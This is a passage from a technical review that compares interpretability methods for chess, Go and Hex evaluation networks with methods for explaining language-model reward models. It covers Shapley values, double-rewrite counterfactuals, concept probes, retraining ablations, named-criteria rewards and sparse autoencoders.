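Tang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the scale of the score. Recent versions of Stockfish calibrate their scores to the chances of winning, so losing more material changes the score less when a player is already losing. The pawn conversion given earlier has the same effect. From an even position, losing a knight (three pawns) lowers the win probability from 50% to 15%, and losing a queen (nine pawns) lowers it to about 1%, a drop only 1.4 times as large. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the whole discrepancy. In a reward model, the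 flattening happens outside the score, in the logistic function σ, so an explanation of the reward and an explanation of the predicted preference can give the same change quite different weights.

All these values come from a search to depth 20. They are a strong engine's estimates of how much a piece matters to the position, and they do not show how much it affects the score from Stockfish's network. Explaining the network requires computing both scores without search, as Monroe and Chalmers did when they removed the pawn on b2. The searched value is still useful as an estimate of what the network should have output.

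### When two pieces do the same job

Suppose two pieces, A and B, defend a queen worth 9, and either one is enough to save it. Removing either piece alone leaves the score unchanged because the other still defends the queen, but removing both lowers the score by 9. Removing pieces one at a time therefore credits each defender with 0, although together they account for 9.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the credit differently. Start without the two defenders, put them back one at a time, and record how much each adds. If A returns first, A adds 9 and B adds 0. If B returns first, B adds 9 and A adds 0. Averaged over the two orders, each defender gets 4.5, and the credits sum to 9. For n pieces, with f(S) as the score when only the pieces in the set S are present, the value of piece i is

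φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

Now take two attackers that can win a queen only together. Removing either one costs 9, so single removal credits them with 18 in total for a queen worth 9. The Shapley value again gives each 4.5. It always divides the right total, but it can't distinguish pieces that can replace each other from pieces that need each other. For that one needs the interaction term,

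I = f(A and B) − f(A alone) − f(B alone) + f(neither),

which is 9 − 9 − 9 + 0 = −9 for the defenders and 9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +9 for the attackers. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores interactions.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) applies Shapley values to individual pieces with SHAP, a common set of methods for computing them. It converts Stockfish's score to White's probability of winning and starts from a board with only the two kings, where the probability is 0.5. The values of the other pieces add up to the difference between 0.5 and White's probability in the full position. In one position, a white rook contributes 0.56 to White's chances, while a black rook blocked in by pawns contributes only 0.32 to Black's. In another, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because, in several of the positions with pieces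 removed, White would have a checkmate if the pawn were not in the way.

Computing the values exactly for n pieces means scoring 2ⁿ positions. Spinnato gives 14 pieces as a practical limit, which requires 16,384 positions. The 30 pieces besides the kings at the start of a game would require more than a billion. Many of the altered positions are also illegal. When one is, Spinnato gives the move to the other side, and if that doesn't help, he assigns a score of 0.5. Both repairs can distort the result, because the extra move may win a piece and a score of 0.5 means even chances regardless of the material left.

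Spinnato warns that a piece's Shapley value is not the change in score from removing that piece. The formula removes half of the other pieces on average, so the value depends largely on boards that look very different from the original. An engine can search such boards, but a network without search that was trained on real games had few like them in its training data. Its scores on them may be poor evidence of how it scored the original position.

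### Highlighting pieces for players

Spinnato gives examples and has not tested the explanations on learners. An earlier method did have such a test. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, remove one piece at a time to find out which pieces matter for the move that an engine chose. If Q(a) is the engine's value for move a, the chosen move m has the share

p(m) = e^Q(m) / Σ e^Q(a),

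summed over all legal moves. A piece gets a high rating if removing it lowers this share while leaving the other moves' values much the same relative to one another. If removing White's queen makes every move worse by the same amount, the shares don't change and the queen gets a low rating.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without help and 72.41% when the board highlighted the pieces that the method rated highly. Two older methods rated pieces by how much removing them changed the engine's values or its overall choice of moves. With highlights from these methods, the players solved 40.84% and 24.60%, both below their rate without help. The improvement with the newer method is harder to interpret, because that method starts from the engine's move, which in a puzzle is normally the solution. Its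 highlights worked as hints, which can help players without showing how the engine found the move.

Studying how a prompt affects a reward model also requires comparing the options with one another, as p(m) does. Changing a word in the prompt may shift the scores of all answers by the same amount, which is meaningless, so one has to score several answers under both prompts and look only at how the differences between their scores change.

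### Why deleting words works badly

The obvious equivalent of removing a piece is deleting a word. Deleting "not" from "You should not combine these two medicines" reverses the advice, while deleting "combine" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Reward models learn from mostly fluent answers, so a low score for the ungrammatical version may be due to either the missing word or the bad grammar.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) applied two word-level methods, SHAP and LIME, to reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. LIME scores many versions of a text with words missing and fits a simple formula to the results. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the scores depend on supportive and safety-related phrasing in context rather than on isolated keywords. They also found that properties of whole answers, such as length and refusal, had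 weak effects individually but mattered in combination. Interactions are thus probably at least as important in text as in chess. However, the word-level evidence for them is weaker, because deleting words at random also disrupts the grammar that links them.

Shapley values for words also lack a natural baseline. In chess, the baseline can be a board with only the two kings, which players agree is a draw. The reward for an empty answer has no such agreed meaning, so the words' contributions would add up to the difference between the full answer's reward and an arbitrary number.

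Most researchers therefore have a language model rewrite the whole answer to change one property, such as its tone. This keeps the text fluent, but one property can rarely change alone. Doubling an answer's length, for example, also adds content. *RATE*, discussed below, aims to hold everything except the chosen property fixed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal counterfactual as one that includes the consequences of the change, so information added by a longer answer would count as an effect of its length. It calls such ideal texts intractable to produce and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations for training reward models. Both definitions are reasonable, but they describe different effects, so anyone who claims that a reward model "rewards length" should specify which definition they are using.

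### Rewriting an answer twice

A language model asked to change an answer's tone often corrects its spelling too. If the reward then rises, the increase may come entirely from the corrected spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting every answer twice and comparing the two rewrites, without using the original.

They demonstrate the problem by measuring how starting with a vowel, which should have no effect, changes the scores of film reviews. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored it at −7.6. When asked to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o removed the "It" but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score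 by 2.0 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again. The result began "It was great to see", correctly spelled, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.

In general, let y be an answer that has the property, y₀ the rewrite without it and y₁ the rewrite of y₀ that restores it. The estimate is the average over many answers of

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀).

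For answers that initially lack the property, the two rewrites come in the opposite order. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Second, the reward must be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the property and whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and one that depends on the side effects. The side-effect part then has the same average in y₁ and y₀, so it cancels.

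The assumption of a simple sum rules out interactions like the one between the two defenders. If a reward model penalizes rudeness more in a well-written answer than in a sloppy one, comparing two polished rewrites will measure the effect of rudeness in polished text, which may be larger than in the original answers. The assumption about direction is doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer usually adds material and shortening it removes some. Reber and colleagues also found answers for which a property makes little sense. For example, they had labelled a neutral question about folding clothes as negative in sentiment. After GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative again, the question described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

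The double-rewrite method did well in tests where the researchers knew the answer or had good reason to expect one. In one test, they added more and more typing errors to reviews starting with a vowel. The estimates from a plain comparison with the other reviews and from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In another test, they treated a classifier of positive and negative reviews as a reward model, since length should hardly affect its output, and selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The plain comparison showed a growing effect of length, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

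The true effect is unknown for real reward models, but the choice of method clearly affects the estimate. The plain comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite. The section "Finding wrong scores without an answer key" covers such biases. Reber and colleagues report an average effect over a data set, which is more like Kaufman's table of piece values than the value of one bishop in one position.

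### Rewriting an answer until the preference flips

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, explain a reward model's preference between two answers to a prompt. They use a list of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in both answers, then rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse in that respect and the other answer to make it better, keeping the changes close to those words. This yields 30 altered answers, and the reward model compares each with the original version of the other answer. Jiang and colleagues call an altered answer a counterfactual if the preference flips and a semifactual if it doesn't.

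They tested the method on three small reward models, with 150 comparisons from each of three data sets. The table shows how often the method found at least one flip on each side, compared with random changes by GPT-4o and with Polyjuice, an older tool for altering text.

| Data | Attribute rewrites | Random rewrites | Polyjuice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 22% | 26% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 21% | 13% |
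| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% | not tested |

This advantage is partly by design, because only the attribute rewrites were meant to push the score towards a flip. The rate is lowest for HelpSteer2, whose answers are much longer, perhaps because a local change matters less in a long text.

The share of comparisons that flip under a given attribute measures how sensitive the reward model is to it. Only one of the three models had trained on the harmlessness data. When GPT-4o made preferred answers worse, this model's ranking of the attributes correlated at only 0.16 and 0.10 with the other two models' rankings, which correlated at 0.68 with each other. It was most sensitive to attributes connected with harm. This is good evidence that the method detects a real difference between the models, because the training data gave an independent reason to expect one. The method also found a probable flaw in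 the same model, which gave a refusal to help someone bet on dog fights a higher score after GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user.

Whether a change flips a pair also depends on how close the two answers' scores were. Lowering the higher score by 1.0 flips a pair that is 0.5 apart but not one that is 2.0 apart, so a high flip rate may mean only that many pairs were close. And because GPT-4o rewrites each answer only once, the flips also include any effect of its general polishing.

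Later work keeps the idea but finds explanations differently. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reuses the attribute prompts and tells the language model to make the worse answer better than the preferred one while changing only the attribute. When changing that attribute isn't enough, the model can't follow both instructions.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a language model trained to compare two scored answers and name behaviours that might explain the difference in score. A rewriter adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and the explanation passes if the reward changes as expected both times. The model is then trained further on passing explanations paired with failing ones. Across three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained model's explanations passed, compared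 with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training and 19% to 23% for the method of Jiang and colleagues.

Requiring both changes gives some protection against the rewriter's side effects. If polishing alone adds 0.5 to any answer, an irrelevant behaviour will pass when the rewriter adds it but fail when the rewriter removes it. A real behaviour worth 0.3 will fail too, because removing it still raises the score by 0.2. He and colleagues also train their model on the same kind of test they use to evaluate it, so some of the improvement may come from learning to name behaviours that are easy to edit. More than half of the explanations still fail after training.

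### Doing without legal moves and an engine

The definition of a counterfactual effect transfers to reward models unchanged, because the original and altered answers respond to the same prompt and the difference between their scores is therefore meaningful. Interactions also need to be handled in reward models, as they do in board-game evaluators. To test whether politeness and length interact, one can write four versions of an answer (plain, polite, long, and both polite and long) and compute the term I from their scores. The same experiment would test the double rewrite's assumption that effects simply add.

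Reward models have no unit like the pawn, however. Chess players know roughly what an extra pawn is worth, but an effect of 0.5 may be large in one reward model and negligible in another. Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by counting flips, since the count stays the same if all the rewards double. Reber and colleagues divide each effect by the spread of the rewards. Both methods allow comparisons between models, but the results depend on which answers are in the data set.

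Text also has no rules that determine which altered answers are acceptable. In chess, a program can check exactly whether a position is legal, though this is a minimal standard because many legal positions would never arise in play. The requirement for natural inputs transfers to text only if the legality check is replaced with a language model to keep the text fluent, a second rewrite to cancel constant side effects, and a test on a property known to be irrelevant, such as whether the text starts with a vowel. Reber and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, and they judge it by reading samples.

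The most serious loss in moving from chess to reward models is the engine, which can check whether a score should have changed. If a chess network's score barely changes after a defender is removed, a deep search can show that the queen is now lost and the score should have fallen. No comparable calculation can show that a reward model is wrong to raise its score when an answer becomes disrespectful. If the change concerns a fact or an exact instruction, an answer key or a program can show which version is correct. Otherwise, people have to compare the original and altered answers without seeing the scores. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a person or a language model label the new comparisons, though for use as training data. The labels could also be used to check the size of an effect. If adding a compliment raises the reward by 1.5, the reward model predicts that 82% of people will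 prefer the version with the compliment. If 50 annotators split evenly, that prediction is off by more than four standard errors, and the reward model overvalues the compliment by those annotators' standard.

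## Explaining a score by human concepts

Removing a knight shows how much that knight matters in one position. A chess teacher would explain the score in more general terms, such as a weak king or active pieces, which apply to many positions. To find such concepts in game networks, researchers train probes to read a concept from the activations, or they try to predict the score from a list of concepts. Both methods need a label for every concept on every input, which a program can usually compute for a chessboard but seldom for a text.

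### Reading concepts from AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. A function for the bishop pair returns 1 or 0, while a mobility function scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took many concepts from the handwritten evaluation of Stockfish 8, whose terms for material, king safety, threats and so on are public, and wrote another 116 for details such as forks, pins and pawn structure. As Sandmann and colleagues note, Stockfish 8's terms serve here as readable descriptions of a position, so the old engine's playing strength is irrelevant.

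The positions came from 100,000 human games. Each numerical concept had 100,000 positions for training the probe, 30,000 for tuning it and 30,000 for testing it. AlphaZero's network consists of 20 blocks, and each block outputs a list z of 16,384 numbers. The probe predicts the concept's value c as a weighted sum, ĉ = a·z + k, and training minimises

average of (ĉ − c)² + λ(|k| + Σ|aᵢ|).

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. The probe therefore has to rely on a few activations, which makes it harder for the probe to work out the concept by itself. McGrath and colleagues measure its accuracy on the test positions by

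r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that always guesses the average has an r² of 0.

They trained such probes on every block at many points in AlphaZero's million training steps. Early in training, a probe could hardly predict Stockfish 8's total score. Accuracy began to rise after about 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards a probe placed after ten blocks had an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results.

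A probe can read some simple concepts, such as the number of pieces on each side, directly from the input. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw input, and for many concepts these did worse than the probes on activations. The input already contains all the information about the position, so the network can only rearrange it into a form that a weighted sum can read.

For threats and material imbalance, accuracy peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a chess transformer, whose early layers matched human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and deeper layers less well. It concludes that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". McGrath and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the network they studied may have used the information and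 then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

An experiment in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) supports the caution. A small network was trained to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild the board from them. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers became worse at telling whether White had a queen, while probes on the rebuilt board improved or stayed at 100%. The rebuilt board depends only on those numbers, so they must still have encoded whether White had a queen. A neural-network probe tracked this information much better. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment* used some probes of that kind, so the limits of linear probes may not explain all of the drift it reports.

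The same study tested its probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and their accuracy fell significantly. Tests on ordinary games can't reveal this weakness. For example, a king-safety probe that actually detects castling will still do well on new ordinary games, because safe kings in those games have usually castled.

### From concepts to the value

A probe says nothing about the score. McGrath and colleagues therefore also predicted the value head's output v from the concepts:

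v̂ = tanh(a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + k),

where tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, as the value head does. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions, separately for each stage of training. When the only concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights approached the usual piece values after about 128,000 steps.

They then used six of Stockfish's terms, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. Material began to count at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000 steps, while space came late and received a low weight. The imbalance term, which gives bonuses for combinations such as the bishop pair, contributed almost nothing.

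Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, checked this order by looking at random samples of 100 games between networks from successive stages, before he saw any of the measurements. He judged that the network at 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material and that the one at 32,000 had a solid one. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the main difference he saw was in king safety. This is good evidence for the order in which AlphaZero learned the concepts, because Kramnik and the regression relied on different data.

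But neither source shows how the network computes its value. The regression uses only positions and scores, so if the network responds to something that usually accompanies a safe king, king safety will get the weight. McGrath and colleagues warn that their probes also measure only correlation and may be detecting a confounder (some other property that occurs together with the concept). Testing for a confounder by changing the position is difficult because changing one concept can change another. For example, if a queen is pinned against its own king, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

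### Encoded and used

A network encodes a concept if its activations contain the concept, and uses it if the concept affects the output. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested encoding and use separately in a network trained by AlphaZero's method to play Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain of pieces. One of the nine concepts they tested is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can fill the other to connect the pieces.

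To find out what the network encodes, they generated 2,500 boards for each concept, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered at random, and trained linear probes to tell the two kinds apart. As a control, they rearranged the cells in the same way on every board. The rearranged boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex, so only a probe's advantage over this control counts as evidence that the network encodes the concept.

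To test which concepts the network uses, the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which the player wins only by completing the pattern. By the end of training, the agent could win with every pattern that connects pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and wasted a move on one in 25% of these tests. The probes also detected this concept less accurately. The agent's training rewarded only winning, so it had little reason to avoid a wasted move once the result was no longer in doubt. A concept can therefore be provably correct and useful to people but of little use to the network.

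The agent's play improved before the probes' accuracy did. Search found the winning replies first, and the network later learned to copy them. Lovering and colleagues concede that a player could pass all the tests for connecting patterns by following the general rule of blocking the opponent's nearly finished chain. They also didn't check whether the network misplayed the boards on which the probe failed to recognise the pattern.

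Pálsson and Björnsson measured more directly how much Stockfish's network uses a concept, by retraining the network without that concept. For the bishop pair, they removed every training position in which only one side had two bishops, trained a new network on the rest and had it play 9,000 games against the normal one.

| Positions missing from training | Score against the normal network | Elo points lost |
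|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The last row is a control, a concept invented to be irrelevant. In the normal network, probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with nearly identical accuracy, yet the bishop pair was worth about twice as much Elo. Across the six concepts, the accuracy of linear probes had a correlation of 0.69 with the Elo loss, below the roughly 0.81 needed for significance at the 5% level with six points. Probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a concept's importance. The drop in accuracy between the normal network and the retrained one correlated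 more strongly with the Elo loss, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural-network probes.

The Elo loss probably understates how much the network relies on a concept. The network that had never seen a position where only one side had a queen valued the queen only about half a pawn less than normal, so it must have inferred most of the queen's value from other positions. The loss therefore measures the benefit of having seen the missing positions, which is smaller than the benefit of knowing what a queen is worth.

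### Labels from players' comments

Most properties of an answer, such as tact, can't be defined by a formula as a bishop pair can. The closest case among board games is a study of Go, *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022). They collected 9,524 games on the full-size board, with 458,182 comments by volunteer reviewers, and trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether a comment would contain a given Go term. They ran the probes on two networks that choose moves, one trained to imitate people and one trained much like AlphaZero.

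A probe's accuracy is the probability that it ranks a random position with the label above a random position without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For 30 Go terms used in comments, accuracy averaged 0.68 in the first network and 0.70 in the second. For patterns that a program detects on the board, such as walls and cuts, the averages were 0.96 and 0.98. The probes were less accurate at predicting the words for these same patterns in comments, scoring 0.70 and 0.74 for "wall" and 0.64 and 0.65 for "cut".

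Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to noise, since reviewers often mention things that didn't happen in the game and leave out things both players can see. The results for ordinary words suggest a further problem. The word "opponents" names no pattern on the board, yet it reached 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "wall" or "cut", presumably because the probes picked up the kind of situation in which reviewers use the word.

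Noise of this kind puts a ceiling on measured accuracy. Suppose that a yes-or-no concept is equally often present and absent, and that a share e of the labels is wrong at random. A probe whose true accuracy is p will then appear to have the accuracy

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a probe that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 70% of the time, and a perfect probe 75%. In Go, the rule-based patterns showed that the networks encoded walls far better than the comments suggested. Someone probing a reward model for tact has no such rule to compare with. Having several annotators label each example can partly make up for this, because how often they agree gives an estimate of the share of wrong labels. It can't correct for a word like "opponents", where the labels consistently track something other than the concept.

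### Probing a reward model

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) apply probes to reward models using MRMBench, their benchmark of six probing tasks for different dimensions of preference. A reward model's results on MRMBench correlate strongly with how well it works in training chatbots. They also find that reward models struggle to capture several dimensions at once. The correlation makes MRMBench useful for choosing a reward model, but it doesn't show that a reward model's scores depend on the information the probes detect. A stronger underlying language model could improve both the probes' results and the chatbot.

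Their second method, inference-time probing, aims to identify the dimensions used in a single score. They report that it reliably measures how confident one can be in the score, and that this leads to better-trained chatbots. These are practical successes, but showing that a score uses a concept also requires an experiment that changes the concept, because probing gave the same result for the bishop pair and the knight pair even though they differed in importance.

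The reward head seems to offer a shortcut, since only the direction w affects the score. One could average the final activations of polite answers (h̄₁) and of impolite ones (h̄₀), and multiply the difference by w. But the constant b cancels, and the result is

w·(h̄₁ − h̄₀) = r̄₁ − r̄₀,

the difference between the two groups' average scores. Anyone could have calculated that without opening the network, and it includes the effect of everything else that polite answers have in common, such as better spelling. (Nadaf's *reward-lens* study also computes concept directions, which "Following the score through the layers" takes up.) Testing for use therefore requires rewritten answers, or pairs in which a single concept decides which answer is right. RewardBench 2 has such pairs for exact instructions. They are the closest equivalent to the forced wins in Hex, and simpler to interpret, because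 a reward model has no search that could find the right answer on the network's behalf.

Predicting the score from concepts needs one change, because of the arbitrary offset for each prompt. Suppose that a polite answer to prompt A scores 6 and a blunt one 5, while for prompt B the scores are 1 and 0. Politeness adds 1 point in both cases. Now suppose the data contain one polite and three blunt answers to A, and three polite and one blunt to B. The polite answers average 2.25 and the blunt ones 3.75, so a regression on the pooled scores would conclude that politeness costs 1.5 points. Fitting differences between answers to the same prompt avoids this:

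r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ≈ Σ aⱼ[cⱼ(x, y₁) − cⱼ(x, y₂)].

With this change, the regression and the probes both transfer to reward models wherever a program can supply the labels. For other concepts, people need to label the examples repeatedly and report how often the labels agree. Reward models also don't play games that an expert like Kramnik could watch to confirm the result, though people could compare chatbots trained with successive versions of a reward model.

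Sandmann and colleagues link concepts to choices without regression. For each layer of a chess network, they calculate how much the moves the layer favours would raise or lower a concept on average. A reward model can choose among sampled answers instead of moves. If the answers it picks from batches of 16 are consistently more flattering than the average answer in those batches, its choices favour flattery or something that goes with it.

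### What a reward model inherits

AlphaZero started from random weights, so if a probe for a concept becomes more accurate during training, the network must have picked up that concept while learning to predict results and moves. A reward model has already been pretrained on a large amount of text, so its activations encode far more than its score needs, and a successful probe may have nothing to do with the preference training.

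Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that inherited biases also affect the scores. They tested ten leading open reward models with collections of language from psychology. Models built on Meta's Llama consistently favoured "agency" (roughly, ambition and competence), while models built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (warmth and connection with others). The difference remained when the models were trained on the same preference data with the same procedure.

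Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to words, both before and after they learned to follow instructions. Differences between these probabilities can serve as reward scores, and those scores showed the same contrast between agency and communion. The team also trained new reward models with different sources and amounts of preference data, and the effect appeared again and persisted.

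AlphaZero's preferences can also depend on the random weights it starts from. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different weights and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Two of the networks gave about 90% of the probability to moving a knight to f6, and the other two preferred a pawn move to a6 almost as strongly. Chess theory sees no major difference between the replies, so game results did little to push the networks toward the same one. Preference data seem to similarly leave open whether a reward model favors agency or communion, and the base model determines which.

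A natural control for a reward model is to run the same probe on its base model. If the accuracy is the same in both, the concept came from pretraining. This control probably doesn't show how much the concept matters. When Pálsson and Björnsson used an untrained network as the baseline, the probes' results tracked the Elo losses no better than they did without a baseline.

The retraining experiment transfers less well to reward models. A developer can delete all the preference pairs that differ in politeness and train a new reward model, but the base model will still have learned about politeness during pretraining. If the score doesn't change, politeness might be unimportant to it, or pretraining might have supplied what the deleted pairs would have taught.

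### Scores built from named terms

A developer can also build the score from human concepts instead of explaining a network afterwards. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) describes Stockfish's old evaluation as the sum of 13 named terms. Mobility, for example, counts the safe squares that the pieces can move to, and a "winnable" term lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win. Every concept encoded in such a sum is also used to compute the score. If king safety contributes −0.4, removing that term raises the score by exactly 0.4. The weights in the regression on AlphaZero's value don't show how removing a concept would change the network's output, because they belong to a separate function that imitates the network.

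Stockfish replaced this evaluation with a network that nobody could read and immediately gained about 80 Elo points, equivalent to scoring 61% against the old version. According to Maharaj and colleagues, the network was about twice as slow, and the gain already reflects that slowdown. The 80 points are a reasonable first estimate of how much weaker the readable evaluation made Stockfish in 2020, though more work on the handwritten terms might have recovered some of them, and the network has improved since.

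ArmoRM resembles the old Stockfish in having named terms, 19 in all, but a language model produces the score for each one, so readers can see what a term is called but not how its score is computed. Benchmarks don't consistently show that using named objectives makes a reward model perform worse. ArmoRM did slightly better than one Skywork model on Nadaf's curated pairs, but far worse than a later Skywork model on RewardBench 2. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of named objectives, because the models differ in many other ways.

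In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) derive 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, from the constitution Anthropic published to describe how its Claude models should behave. Their experiments use the 89 criteria whose scores varied enough among the answers or that they wanted to adjust. A language model scores each answer on every criterion and also ranks the answers using the constitution as a guide. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to predict the rankings.

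When Gemma supplied the rankings, sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for another model and negative for a third. Gaebler and colleagues then penalised sycophancy and trained the models on the answers that scored best under the new reward. To measure the effect, they asked the models to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who didn't. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially in all three models, including for a type of text absent from the training data. An unwanted incentive would have been much harder to find and correct in an ordinary reward model.

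This experiment shows that the weights have the intended effect, but it doesn't measure what is lost by making the reward readable. Gaebler and colleagues compared their reward with established neural reward models. On prompts that set helpfulness against harmlessness, two of their three versions agreed with the neural models about as often as the neural models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on other tasks. Agreement is a poor measure of quality here, since a reward that corrects a common bias should disagree with models that have it.

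Playing two chess engines against each other shows which is stronger, because the rules determine the winner. For reward models, the closest substitute is to train one chatbot on each reward, have people compare their answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and convert the result to Elo. If the chatbot trained on the black-box reward wins 61% of the comparisons, it leads by about 80 points. But if it wins partly because people enjoy flattery, some of that lead exists because the other chatbot flatters less, an improvement that the comparison counts as a loss.

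### What the concepts leave out

No list of concepts predicts a network's score exactly. The remainder, v − v̂, is called the residual, and it may contain insight that the concepts miss or simply the network's errors. In chess, a deep search can tell which. Suppose the concepts predict 0.30 for a position and the network gives 0.55. If the search returns 0.60, the network saw something real, and if it returns 0.28, the network was wrong. For many positions, with t as the result of the search, one can fit

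t − v̂ ≈ β(v − v̂).

A β near 1 means search confirms what the network adds to the concepts, and a β near 0 means the addition is mostly noise. The search should use a different engine, or a tablebase where one exists, because a search that uses the same network may repeat its mistakes.

Stockfish gained 80 points when it followed the network instead of the 13 terms, so the network's differences from those terms must have been improvements on balance. One would expect this from a network trained to predict the results of searches.

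Single residuals can be informative too. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish 8's total score was most wrong. In all 12 that the probe rated too highly for White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges first, but AlphaZero's network may have to score a position halfway through one. The largest errors therefore came from a difference in how the two engines divide work between search and evaluation, which any chess player could confirm by looking at the next move.

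For reward models, Gaebler and colleagues provide a case in which the residual was certainly harmful, because they had planted the bias themselves. They altered preference labels so that job recommendations matched gender stereotypes more often, then trained a neural reward model and a weighted sum of named criteria on those labels. Chatbots trained on the neural rewards picked up the bias, while those trained on the named criteria changed little. The criteria recorded whether an answer treated men and women differently, but not which group benefited, so the weighted sum could hardly express a stereotype. The neural model learned the stereotype that the criteria left out. If the labels had instead contained a sound judgement that no criterion covered, the weighted sum's failure to learn it would have been a defect.

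Without that knowledge, the test transfers only to answers that someone can check, such as factual ones. People can say which version of a condolence letter they prefer, but they may share the reward model's bias or be unable to give a reason. Klein recounts that Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess program Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with a move the program kept making and was told, "Nah, you just don't play like that". A chess programmer can test a verdict like this by searching deeper or playing more games, but no calculation can show whether a reader who says the same of a letter has noticed a real fault or is expressing a taste.

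## Splitting the network into sparse features

Sparse features can reveal properties that nobody would have thought to look for, such as one reward model's tendency to give lower scores to text containing web addresses, while probes and regressions test only concepts listed in advance. Board games help most with naming the features, because a few lines of code can check, for example, whether a feature marks the squares a knight can reach.

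### Learning a dictionary

Single numbers in an activation seldom have a clear meaning. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have numbers, by giving each concept a direction that involves many numbers at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Given an activation h, it computes a strength for every feature i in its dictionary,

fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ·(h − k) + cᵢ),

and rebuilds the activation as

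ĥ = k + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the u's, the d's and the constants to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises active features. The directions dᵢ all have length 1, because training could otherwise shrink the second term by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

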